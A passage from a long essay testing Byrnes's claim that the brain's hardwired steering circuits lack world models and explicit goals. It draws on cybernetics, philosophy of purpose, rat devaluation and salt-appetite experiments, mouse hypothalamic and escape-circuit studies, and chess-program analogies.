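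The correction doesn't show that the wasps have a world model. A wasp might break out of the loop because she understands that another check would be useless, or because the urge to check weakens with repetition. The Peckhams' wasp gave up the check after about four repetitions on the first day and seven on the last, so she didn't seem to be learning that it was pointless.

Baerends's study of wasps that look after several nests at once suggests more than a reflex. A wasp visits a nest without bringing food, and the number of caterpillars she delivers later depends on what she found there. By changing the contents of artificial nests, Baerends showed that a single visit could influence her behavior for the rest of that day and even the next. She must therefore retain information about a nest she can no longer see, whereas a thermometer's state follows only the present temperature. But a rule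 such as "bring more if there were few" would be enough to explain her deliveries, and she could follow it without predicting what would happen to the larva if she brought less.

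## What it is to have an explicit goal for the future

A system has an explicit goal if it represents a future outcome and uses that representation to choose what it does. Someone who phones a bakery on Monday to order a cake for Saturday has an explicit goal, because she has an idea of eating the cake and that idea is part of why she phones. A digger wasp that brings more food to an emptier nest may instead be following a rule about what she found there earlier.

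Byrnes's second premise is that an agent needs explicit goals for the future. Many systems reach a particular state without representing it beforehand, and some scientists have thought that this is all there is to purpose.

### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a definition of purpose intended to apply equally to animals and machines. They considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They called behavior purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, but a clock is not, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving toward any final condition.

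The torpedo works by negative feedback: it measures how far off course it is and turns to reduce the error. Suppose it corrects a fraction k of the error each second. Then

e_next = (1 − k) × e_now

where e is the error in degrees. If k is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If k is 2.5, the torpedo overcorrects, and the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, so it swings more and more widely and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that people with damage to the cerebellum have a similar problem. When they lift a glass of water, the hand swings further from side to side as it nears the mouth, until the water spills.

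The paper also distinguishes predictive from non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Only the cat's behavior depends on anything like a represented future, but the paper's definition counts both as purposeful.

Taylor (1950) attacked the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, and Nahas (2025) recounts two of his counterexamples in *Organisms as Agents*. By that definition, a roulette wheel acquires a purpose when someone adds a weight to it, because it then tends toward a final condition. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January also acquires a purpose, because it has reached a final condition that coincides with another event.

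Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complained that there was hardly anything in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". According to Nahas, they changed their classification to include passive purposeful behavior, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. They insisted that we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without studying what is inside the object. Their position is consistent, but it accepts the result that Taylor had offered as absurd.

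### Ending up somewhere

Later philosophers tried to keep the feedback approach while excluding roulette wheels. They looked for systems that can reach the same state from different starting points and return to it after a disturbance. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl does both, but nobody thinks the marble is trying to reach the bottom.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that the marble is too simple, so Bedau considers ways to require more complexity. One requirement is that two independent forces restore the system to its goal state. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets this condition, since both gravity and magnetism pull the bob back, but adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal. Another requirement is that the restoring effect depend on how the system is put together, so that taking the system apart ends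 the effect. The marble meets this condition too, because shattering the bowl would end the effect. Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to what is good.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a salmon can swim toward the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry similarly observed in 1918, in a passage that Nahas quotes, that a person can hunt for a pin when there is none to find. A missing pin can't send out signals that correct the search, but the searcher's idea of a pin exists before the search begins and can explain why she looks in the sewing box and not in the refrigerator.

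Okasha thinks that an inner representation of the end state is the best candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common. He is less sure that it covers every process biologists have called goal-directed, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog, but a theory of explicit goals does not have to cover such cases.

### Set points and rewards

A thermostat may seem to have an inner representation of its goal too. Okasha says a system can produce goal-directed behavior by comparing an inner state that represents its goal with the actual state, then changing the actual state to match. The setting on a thermostat's dial is arguably such an inner state. When the dial is set to 20 degrees, the setting represents that temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the temperature of the room.

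A thermostat set to 20 degrees responds to the current difference between that setting and the room's temperature. It does not represent what the temperature will be in an hour, or choose heating because of what heating would lead to. A more advanced controller with the same set point might predict the temperature under several heating schedules and pick the cheapest one that gets the room to 20 degrees by seven in the morning. This controller uses a represented future outcome to choose what to do.

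People often act on a future need before there is anything to correct. Byrnes gives the example of not drinking water now so that he won't have to pee later. A feedback circuit for a full bladder would have no error to respond to yet. He also doubts that feedback in the brain always involves a set point. Some hunger neurons in the hypothalamus respond to hormones from the stomach, gut and fat cells, and they influence pain tolerance and heat production as well as hunger. Byrnes counts this as feedback control but finds no clear set point or error signal in it.

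Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2008), in *More than control freaks*, criticise a theory of social understanding for treating goals only as part of a feedback mechanism that controls action. They argue that goals also serve to evaluate and motivate. For example, if the woman who ordered the cake hears that the bakery may go on strike, she will think of this as bad news. Her goal affects how she judges the news even if there is nothing for her to do yet, or she decides to do nothing at all. A thermostat, by contrast, is unaffected by a forecast of snow and responds only when the room gets cold.

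An explicit goal also differs from a reward signal. Byrnes describes pleasure as a brain signal that marks something good happening now, whereas a goal can represent something still a week away. The signal for the same thing also varies with the person's state, so a first doughnut after a long day is rewarding but a tenth is not. Someone who has just eaten ten doughnuts can still plan to buy one tomorrow, because she can predict that she will be hungry again.

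### How psychologists test for goals

A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because pressing has been followed by food so often that the sight of the lever is now enough to trigger the movement. The rat can't tell us which explanation is right, and both predict that it will press when hungry.

Psychologists separate them with outcome devaluation, in which they make the food unattractive and see whether the rat still works for it. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. A second kind arrived in the same chamber whether or not the rats pressed. Then, with no lever available, the experimenters gave the rats one kind of pellet and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. One group developed an aversion to the pellets they had earned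 by pressing, and the other to the free pellets.

Finally the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had developed an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than those averse to the free ones.

The test has to take place without food, because if pressing still delivered the pellets, the rats could learn by trial and error that it now led to something disgusting. They had never pressed the lever and got a pellet they disliked, so they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now bad. Illness alone can't explain the result, since both groups had been ill. A general dislike of the chamber can't explain it either, since both kinds of pellet had arrived there.

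Adams showed in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982) that the amount of training matters. He let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500. In each group, some rats then learned to associate the pellets with illness, while the control rats did not. Rats with the aversion pressed less than their controls after 100 rewarded presses, but about as much after 500, even though they no longer wanted the pellets. With enough practice, an action that had depended on its outcome had become a habit.

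Pressing a lever can therefore serve an explicit goal early in training but not later. Habits are learned too, so an action can be learned without having an explicit goal. DQN, a game-playing program that stores an estimate of long-run reward for each move, behaves much like the rats trained with 500 presses. If a designer changed the treasure behind the door from a prize to a penalty, DQN would keep opening the door until it had received the penalty often enough to revise its estimates. Butlin holds that DQN acts for the sake of reward because of how it learned, but its moves are habits by the devaluation test.

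Okasha explains that Dickinson later set out two criteria for a goal-directed action. The action must be sensitive to whether the animal currently wants the outcome and to whether the action causes the outcome. Devaluing the outcome tests the first criterion. The second requires the animal to learn, for example, that food which used to follow one action now follows another. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha considers the second too demanding, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new causal connection.

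A result like Adams and Dickinson's does not show how much the rat represents, and the rat may not think about the future in any rich sense. In Byrnes's model, the thought of pressing the lever could bring up a forecast of the pellet, the forecast could raise a prediction of disgust, and the resulting negative valence would stop the thought. This meets the definition of an explicit goal in a modest way, since a forecast outcome affects what the rat does.

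### A bacterium that finds food

The gut bacterium *E. coli* reaches food without forecasting anything. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, then tumbles for a tenth of a second and sets off in a nearly random direction. As it swims, it compares the concentration of certain chemicals now with that of a few seconds earlier. If conditions are improving, it tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in good directions than in bad ones.

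A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose a bacterium can swim only toward the food or away from it, at 20 micrometres per second, and each tumble gives it an even chance of either direction. If its runs toward the food last 1.5 seconds on average and its runs away last 1 second, then one run of each kind takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, a net gain of 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, ignoring the time spent tumbling. In ten minutes it will get about 2.4 millimetres closer, which is more than a thousand times its length.

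Unlike a marble, the bacterium keeps a record of the recent past, but it never works out where the food is and can't turn toward it. Nothing in the mechanism represents arriving at the food. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals it can't use as food. Its swimming depends on how its receptors respond to a chemical, even if reaching that chemical does it no good.

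The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose views Okasha discusses, held that a bacterium's movement has a goal encoded in a genetic program. Okasha replies that the genome is not a fixed set of instructions that controls behavior, and that the idea of a program is at best a metaphor. Even if the metaphor were accurate, instructions to tumble less while conditions are improving would not need to refer to food.

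### A chess program that looks ahead

A hand-written chess program is as hardwired as the bacterium, but it does represent future outcomes. Programmers give it the rules of chess, a procedure for listing legal moves, and a formula for scoring positions. A simple formula counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's.

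Suppose the program looks three moves ahead: its own move, the opponent's reply, and its own next move. It scores each possible first move by assuming that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply and that it will then choose its own best continuation:

Score(move) = min over replies [ max over next moves E(position) ]

where E is the result of the scoring formula. If the two sides start out level, capturing a pawn with the queen gains 1 point immediately. But if the opponent can then take the queen and the program can take nothing back, the move scores 1 − 9 = −8. Another move puts a knight where it checks the king and attacks a rook. This gains nothing at first. But if the opponent can't capture the knight and has to move the king, the program can take the rook next, so the move scores 5.

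The program plays the knight move because of a future position in which the rook is gone. It would also do well on a version of the devaluation test. If a programmer changed the value of a rook to zero, the program would stop favoring the knight move on its next turn, without any practice games. So a hardcoded program can have an explicit goal, while a learned habit lacks one.

The chess program's goal is narrow. It can't decide to let a child win, and it pursues a high score, which its programmers chose because high scores usually lead to victory. Because it looks only three moves ahead, it would take a rook even if that allowed checkmate soon after those three moves. Some people would deny that it is an agent, for example because it loses nothing by being checkmated, but their reason can't be that it doesn't represent the future.

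To find an explicit goal in the Steering Subsystem, we would need to find something in it that represents what different actions would lead to, as the program's list of moves and positions does. Byrnes thinks the cortex does this.

### From a taste for sugar to a plan for cake

Byrnes's main example of an explicit goal is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake he had enjoyed two years earlier. As with the candy, his hardwired response to the first bite had trained his learned predictors to react strongly to the thought of eating the cake.

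To explain planning, Byrnes imagines a series of thoughts that get closer to actually getting the cake, from idly musing about it, to considering how he might get some, to deciding to do it. Over a lifetime, the predictors learn that musing sometimes leads to plans, and that plans sometimes lead to getting what one wanted. So once the cake itself seems good, the earlier thoughts start to seem good too.

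To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose eating the cake is worth 10. If a firm decision leads to cake nine times in ten, the decision is worth 9. If a workable plan leads to a decision half the time, the plan is worth 4.5, and if musing leads to a plan one time in ten, musing is worth 0.45. Each step toward the cake raises the valence, so the new thought tends to replace the old one, while a step back to musing lowers it. The brain therefore tends to move from musing to a plan to carrying it out, although no hardwired circuit contains the plan.

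Vividly imagining a mouthful of cake might bring the idea of eating it to mind more strongly than looking up the nearest cash machine does, but the trip to the cash machine is more likely to result in cake. If the predictors responded only to how strongly the idea was active, people would daydream instead of running errands. Byrnes argues that the cortex must contain signals that distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, since people can usually tell the two apart, and that the predictors learn early in life to use those signals. This is a reasonable guess, but he does not say what the signals are and admits that he has no rigorous model of this step, so a central part of explicit planning remains unexplained.

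A person's plan can depend on how they will feel later, even though their hardwired circuits respond to how they feel now. Suppose Byrnes feels sick on the day he needs to order a cake for next week. The nausea makes the thought of ordering unpleasant, as it did with the candy. But he knows he will be well when the cake arrives, so he may order it anyway, perhaps because he likes to think of himself as someone with good foresight.

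### How explicit a goal must be

Byrnes's series of thoughts suggests that explicitness is a matter of degree. Idle musing represents a future outcome but hardly affects what he does, while a decision to phone the bakery affects it a great deal. Representations also differ in how far ahead they reach and how much they include. Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked predictions by complexity. A cat chasing a mouse has to predict only the mouse's path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The rat with its lever, the heating controller and the chess program all use forecasts, but none can form a goal as open-ended as getting out of debt.

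The distinction is still useful. Okasha points out that there can be borderline cases between genuine and merely apparent goals even if there are clear cases on either side. The woman ordering a cake has an explicit goal, and a marble in a bowl does not. The representation need not be conscious, so we can count a rat's forecast of food as one without settling what the rat is aware of.

Applied strictly, though, the second premise excludes some animals that most people would call agents. *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, takes long detours around obstacles and loses sight of its prey on the way. It scans the route first, as if planning, but according to research that Okasha cites, it follows a rule of thumb and heads in a direction that depends on the horizontal lines it can see. If that is right, the spider may never represent catching its prey, and Byrnes's premise would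 imply that it is not an agent even while hunting. The premise might also exclude a newborn baby, and it clearly excludes the swimming bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent.

Byrnes could accept these results or restrict the claim, as with the first premise, this time to agents that plan. The restriction would leave him with the narrower conclusion that, if his model is right, the Steering Subsystem is not a planner. Someone who counts the spider as an agent without explicit goals would need a different reason to deny that the hypothalamus is an agent, such as its dependence on the rest of the body.

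## What the brain's hardwired circuits do on their own

Byrnes's third premise is that the Steering Subsystem neither understands the world nor has explicit goals. He supports it mostly by arguing from how he thinks the brain must be designed, but experiments can test parts of it more directly. Neuroscientists have activated small groups of hypothalamic neurons, traced a reaction from the eye to the midbrain neurons that start it, and observed how animals cope without a cortex. In most of these experiments the rest of the brain was still working, so we need some care to tell what the hardwired part contributed.

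### Attack on command

In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in one small part of the hypothalamus. Blue light from an implanted fibre then made those neurons fire. Male mice rarely attack female or castrated male intruders, but 11 of 16 did so within about five seconds of the light coming on. Nine of the 11 did it again in a second session some days later. Eight control mice, with little or none of the protein, showed no obvious change.

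The experimenters also tried less suitable targets:

| Target | Males that attacked with the light on |
|---|---|
| Female or castrated male | 11 of 16 |
| Anaesthetised mouse, lying still | 6 of 10 |
| Anaesthetised mouse, moved by the experimenter | All |
| Inflated glove, lying still | 2 of 8 |
| Inflated glove, moved by the experimenter | 6 of 8 |

With nothing in the cage to attack, the light did little except make some mice explore more, so the neurons don't just trigger a fixed series of bites. The mouse has to find a target and aim at it, and may well use its whole brain to do so. Lin and colleagues suggest that the region produces something like a motive to attack, or helps turn what the mouse senses into movement.

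The glove experiment supports the conclusion that once these neurons are firing, the mouse often attacks even if the target is a glove. It doesn't show that the circuit works without information about the target, because the light bypasses the inputs that normally determine whether the neurons fire. Information about the other mouse's sex does normally reach the circuit. When Lin and colleagues recorded from 104 neurons in the region, 43 fired more when another male was present. Of 18 neurons that responded only to males, 14 fired below their resting rate when a female came in, and most of those 14 responded to a male before the two mice had touched.

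Mating can still suppress the attack. Before a male had mounted a female, the light made him attack her in more than 80 percent of trials. During intromission the same light often failed to trigger an attack, but after ejaculation it worked as well as it had before mounting. Light four times as bright overcame the suppression in five of seven mice. This looks like competition between two signals of different strength, which doesn't require comparing the outcomes of fighting and mating.

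Lin and colleagues used a drug to silence neurons in the region in 33 other males. These mice started fights later and fought for less time, and a quarter did not attack at all. Eight days later they were as aggressive as before. The neurons therefore contribute to natural aggression as well as to artificially triggered aggression.

### Hunger before the food arrives

Another group of neurons in the hypothalamus, the AgRP neurons, becomes more active when an animal goes without food. Their activity drops sharply within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite. Because these neurons are nearly silent during a meal, it was hard to explain how they could make an animal eat it.

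In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to stimulate the neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the chamber, then switched off the light and brought the food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after a night without food. Every mouse did this on its first trial, so the mice had not learned to do it. Even one minute of light raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect grew with longer stimulation, levelled off at about half an hour, and was only a little weaker when the food was delayed by 30 minutes.

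After the stimulation, mice that had learned to press a lever for food pressed it 223 times on average, against 28 for a lever that did nothing, even though each pellet required more presses than the last. Hunger neurons can hardly contain instructions about levers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons make food more rewarding for some time afterward, and the mouse uses what it has learned about getting it. Byrnes proposes a similar division of labour.

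A thermostat heats the room only while the room is too cold, whereas the hunger neurons affect a meal that begins after they have stopped firing. A signal that builds up elsewhere in the brain and fades slowly would have the same effect without representing a meal, so the delay may not be preparation for the future. The neurons that produce thirst don't have this delayed effect. When Chen and colleagues stimulated them with water available, mice licked about 508 times, compared with 3 for controls, but an hour of stimulation beforehand made no difference to later drinking. If the hypothalamus had a general way to work out how to prepare for future needs, we might expect hunger and thirst to be more alike, whereas separate rules for each need could easily differ.

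The hunger neurons also become less active when an animal encounters cues it has learned to associate with food. Learned predictions can therefore reach hardwired circuits, as the scorecard in Byrnes's model requires.

However, a circuit can be hardwired and still be replaceable. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, adult mice starve to death if experimenters destroy these neurons, but mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally. Some of the neurons' connections form only about a week after birth, and the young brain apparently develops another way to keep the animal fed.

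### From a shadow to a run

The mouse that runs from a dark shape overhead has so far been an example of a hardwired reaction. Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018), in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, worked out much of the circuit behind it. They showed mice expanding dark spots whose contrast with the background varied. The higher the contrast, the more often the mice escaped and the faster they ran. This behavior is described well by a simple model in which the mouse runs if the level of threat exceeds a threshold, and runs faster the further the threat is above that threshold.

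In recordings from moving mice, the two parts of the model matched two neighbouring areas of the midbrain. Neurons in the deep layers of the superior colliculus fire more as the threat grows, and their activity predicts whether the mouse will escape. Neurons in the periaqueductal gray, just below, become active only if the mouse escapes, and they control how vigorously it runs. The connection from the first area to the second is weak and unreliable, so faint activity usually fails to get across. Strong activity gets across partly because neurons in the colliculus excite one another and keep the signal going. Evans and colleagues suggest this weak connection is the threshold.

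The team also used a drug to silence parts of the brain. Ten mice with the colliculus silenced no longer escaped from the shadow. Seven mice with the periaqueductal gray silenced froze instead of running. Silencing the visual cortex in four mice made them run less vigorously, but they seemed to escape just as often, though four mice are too few to rule out a small effect on how often they escaped. Still, these results are good evidence for Byrnes's claim that the brainstem has its own detector for such shapes and doesn't need the cortex to recognise a hawk.

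Comparing a signal with a threshold doesn't require a concept of a hawk or a prediction of being eaten. The run is more complicated, because the mice ran to a shelter and the genome can't have specified where the experimenters would put it. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) points out that a fleeing animal has to keep correcting its path and stop in the right place. Hardwired circuits may determine whether the mouse runs while learned ones supply the destination.

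*Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* stresses that an animal that has noticed a predator often waits before it flees, and sometimes doesn't flee at all. Mice also respond differently depending on the threats they have met before. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* considers two places where that change might happen. It could happen in the colliculus, which would mean part of the Steering Subsystem learns from experience. Or it could happen in areas that send signals to the colliculus, including the visual cortex and the basal ganglia, in which case the midbrain's rule could stay the same while its input changed.

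Natural selection can adjust the rule too. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Decides to Flee or Freeze* reports a comparison of two related species of deer mice, one of which flees more readily. When researchers reduced activity in that species' periaqueductal gray, it took more to make the mice flee, and they behaved more like the other species. The difference in how the two species respond to danger may therefore depend largely on one threshold.

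### The Dead Sea salt experiment

These reactions are fairly rigid, so they are easy cases for Byrnes. Robinson and Berridge (2013) describe a harder case in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. When one lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. After a second lever appeared, it got sugar water, and after a third, it got nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of the levers. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

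After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats two drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were short of salt, a state none of them had been in before. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it, grasped it and gnawed it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and went on ignoring the third. When they later tasted the salt water, which had always disgusted them, they licked their lips. Some days afterward, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever partly lost its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

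A learner that kept a single number for each lever, like DQN's estimates of future reward, could not have done this. Its number for the salt lever would have been negative at the start of the test, and the learner could have raised it only after the lever had led to something good. These rats had never had a pleasant experience of strong salt, whereas the rats in the devaluation experiments with food pellets had at least been ill after eating the food.

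Byrnes's explanation is that the rats had learned to predict the taste of salt, and that hardwired circuits combined this prediction with a signal of what the body needed. Suppose s is the learned forecast of saltiness, from 0 to 1, and n is the body's need for salt, also from 0 to 1. One rule that would work is

V = s × (3n − 1)

where V is valence and the numbers 3 and 1 are only for illustration. On an ordinary day n is 0, so a lever that reliably predicts salt, with s = 1, gets a valence of −1. When the body is short of salt, n is 1 and the same lever gets +2. The third lever predicts no salt, so s is 0 and its valence stays at 0 on both days. The rat has nothing new to learn, because only n has changed. Natural selection could have supplied the rule, since animals have needed salt for as long as there have been rats, and the rule makes no mention of levers.

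Other findings fit the idea that the value of salt depends on the state of the body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons fell below its resting level when normal rats drank salty water, but in rats short of salt it rose even higher than it had for sugar. The need for salt also changes how taste areas in the hindbrain respond to sodium, according to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. However, these are responses to salt already on the tongue, and Byrnes's account requires the same reversal when salt is only predicted.

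Robinson and Berridge explain their result by a theory of incentive salience, which is the power of a cue to attract an animal and make it "want" what the cue predicts. They use an equation from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. If we leave out rewards that come later, it reduces to

V = r + log κ

Here r is the value the rat learned for the cue, and κ reflects the present state of the brain's motivation circuits. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −2 and a salt shortage raises κ to 100, V becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6, so the cue is immediately attractive.

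But if κ increased to 100 for every cue, the third lever's value would rise from 0 to 4.6, and it would attract the rats even more than the salt lever did. The rats ignored that lever, so the boost must apply only to cues that bring saltiness to mind. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say the rats must have used a memory of the salty sensation separate from any memory of its value. Their account therefore agrees with Byrnes's that the brain combines a learned prediction of saltiness with the body's current need.

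The disagreement is mainly about where the brain combines information about the lever and the salt shortage. Robinson and Berridge attribute this to a network that includes the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum, dopamine neurons in the midbrain and part of the prefrontal cortex. They examined the brains of 21 other rats for a protein that marks recently active neurons. The combination of lever and salt shortage produced the largest increase in part of the accumbens, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. But that doesn't show that the accumbens combined the information, because an area that only received the result would become active too. If the accumbens did combine it, the hypothalamus may only signal that the body is short of salt, which would make the hardwired part simpler than Byrnes supposes.

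The rats' behaviour at the lever counts against a third possibility, that they knew the lever came before salt, felt that they needed salt, and reasoned that they should go to the lever. The salt water had always arrived whether or not they touched the lever, so a rat that was planning to get salt had no reason to gnaw the metal. A valence signal that favours anything associated with salt would explain the gnawing. Robinson and Berridge also note that in some earlier experiments, rats newly short of salt did not take actions that used to get them salt until they had tasted salt while short of it.

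For Byrnes, the experiment is an example of hardwired circuits making an animal's behavior more flexible without a plan. It doesn't prove that those circuits have no plan, because his explanation and the rival one both start from a model of how the brain computes value.

### Animals and children without most of the cortex

Experimenters have often removed the cortex from rats and found that the rats can still do a lot. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that rats missing nearly all of their neocortex, the large outer part of the cortex, still feed, groom, swim, fight and find their way around. They mate even after losing more than 95 percent of it. They often do these things at the wrong time or place, and they are bad at learning about places and contexts, but they can still learn to respond to a simple cue. This is more than we would expect if the hardwired part had no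 understanding and no goals, since an animal without its learning structures should then be capable of little more than a set of reactions.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker used evidence of this kind to argue, in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), that a system in the upper brainstem brings together the choice of a target, the choice of an action and the animal's motivation. He also argued that this system is organised for conscious function. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* describes what he calls primary consciousness as the ability to combine sensations with one's "immediate goals and feelings" to guide behaviour. If the brainstem does that by itself, then something in it has goals, at least for the next few moments, which would count against Byrnes's premise.

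Merker also relied on evidence from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cortex. In a passage reproduced in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he says that the only published study of such children under nearly ideal conditions found all four it examined to be conscious. He joined an internet group for parents and carers of these children, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and in 2004 spent a week with five of the families at Disney World. He judged the children, who were between ten months and five years old, to be awake and responsive to their surroundings.

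This testimony is moving, and it is a good reason not to assume that such children feel nothing. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the groups were small and the messages came from people who knew and loved the children. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, which is sympathetic to the idea of consciousness without a cortex, notes that brain scans of children described as lacking a cortex show a remnant of the frontal lobe. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, agrees that the midbrain is crucial for consciousness in the sense of being awake, but distinguishes being awake from having subjective experience. Byrnes's premise requires a further distinction, because a child could be awake and have experiences without representing a future outcome and acting to bring it about.

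Experiments on the hunger neurons give another reason for caution. Mice that lose these neurons as newborns eat almost normally, but mice that lose them as adults starve. A brain that develops without a cortex may likewise use its remaining parts for work they wouldn't do in a brain with one.

There is also a problem with the surgery. Taking out the neocortex leaves other learning structures in place, while cutting across the brain just above the midbrain disconnects nearly everything in front of the cut, including the hypothalamus. Neither operation leaves exactly the parts that Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem:

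| Part of the brain | After removal of the neocortex | After a cut above the midbrain | In the Steering Subsystem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Gone | Disconnected | No |
| Striatum | Kept | Disconnected | No |
| Cerebellum | Kept | Kept | No |
| Hypothalamus | Kept | Disconnected | Yes |
| Midbrain and the rest of the brainstem | Kept | Kept | Yes |

If a rat without a neocortex learns to respond to a cue, it could be learning with its striatum or cerebellum, as Byrnes's model would allow. That result doesn't show that a hardwired circuit can learn, let alone plan. An animal whose brainstem was cut off from everything above it would be a better test of what the brainstem can do, though a poor test of the hypothalamus.

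The two kinds of animal have been confused in this debate. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* reports that Merker first defended his view with rats that he thought had lost only the cortex. He later said that they were "mesencephalic" animals, in which the midbrain is the highest part of the brain still in control, and concluded that the midbrain was both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If he was right about the surgery, the rats acted without the striatum's help, so their behavior is more direct evidence about the brainstem than he first thought. The paper rejects his conclusion and maintains that the cortex is necessary for subjective experience in humans. Both sides of this dispute about experience could still accept that a midbrain can orient an animal toward a target without forecasting what will happen when the animal gets there.

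### A brain with thousands of cell types

Recent atlases of the mouse brain list thousands of neuron types. A disproportionate share of these types are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, propose that this reflects a division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, similar to the one Byrnes draws.

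They describe the relation between neurons and types by a power law:

T = c × N^a

where T is the number of cell types in a region, N is its number of neurons, and c and a are constants. They find that a is below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. If a were 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about 1.6 times as many types. If a were 1.2, it would have about 16 times as many. Chen and Macosko think that the cortex grows by repeating the same units, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network without rewriting its code, while the steering regions need new kinds of cell for new jobs.

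The circuit for swallowing, in the lower brainstem, has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and take account of breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. Chen and Macosko describe swallowing as one of hundreds of such patterns. Even a single routine in the Steering Subsystem can be intricate, which makes it harder to call the subsystem simple.

The cell counts support the idea that these regions contain many specialised innate circuits, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of Byrnes's account. Chen and Macosko use his names for the two subsystems and his comparison with business logic, so their proposal applies his division to new data rather than reaching it independently. A count of cell types also can't show what the cells compute, and a hardwired planner would presumably need specialised parts too.

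Chen and Macosko's statement that the steering subsystem "provides the goal" is compatible with Byrnes's view, although it sounds like the opposite. They explain it with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess. One part of the program checks whether the game has ended in checkmate and gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. AlphaZero developed all its strategies because of that check, but the check never looks ahead or picks a move. In the same way, a circuit that makes sugar pleasant can give an animal a goal without having one.

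They also mention case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. Stimulation is very unlikely to give someone the idea of an admired colleague, so these cases suggest that deep circuits can produce shame without any such idea. But the people who report the shame still have a cortex, and may be using it to interpret the effects of the stimulation.

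### How much depends on the dividing line

Byrnes's best-supported claim is that hardwired circuits can produce useful behavior without learned concepts. Mice escaped from a shadow while a drug silenced their visual cortex, and well-fed mice ate the first time light activated their hunger neurons. These results don't depend on his division of the brain.

There is also reasonable evidence that the circuits researchers have studied closely lack explicit goals. Researchers can explain the decision to flee by a threshold, the later meal by a signal that builds up, and the response to the salt lever by a forecast combined with a need, without supposing that the circuit represents different actions and their outcomes. Chen and Macosko give an example of a drive that goes wrong because it lacks such a representation. Caribou time their migration by day length, but the plants they eat respond to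 temperature. As the climate has warmed, the migration and the plants have become less synchronized, yet the caribou still time their departure by day length. But researchers have studied only a few of the hundreds of circuits in these regions this closely, so they may yet find one that represents actions and their outcomes.

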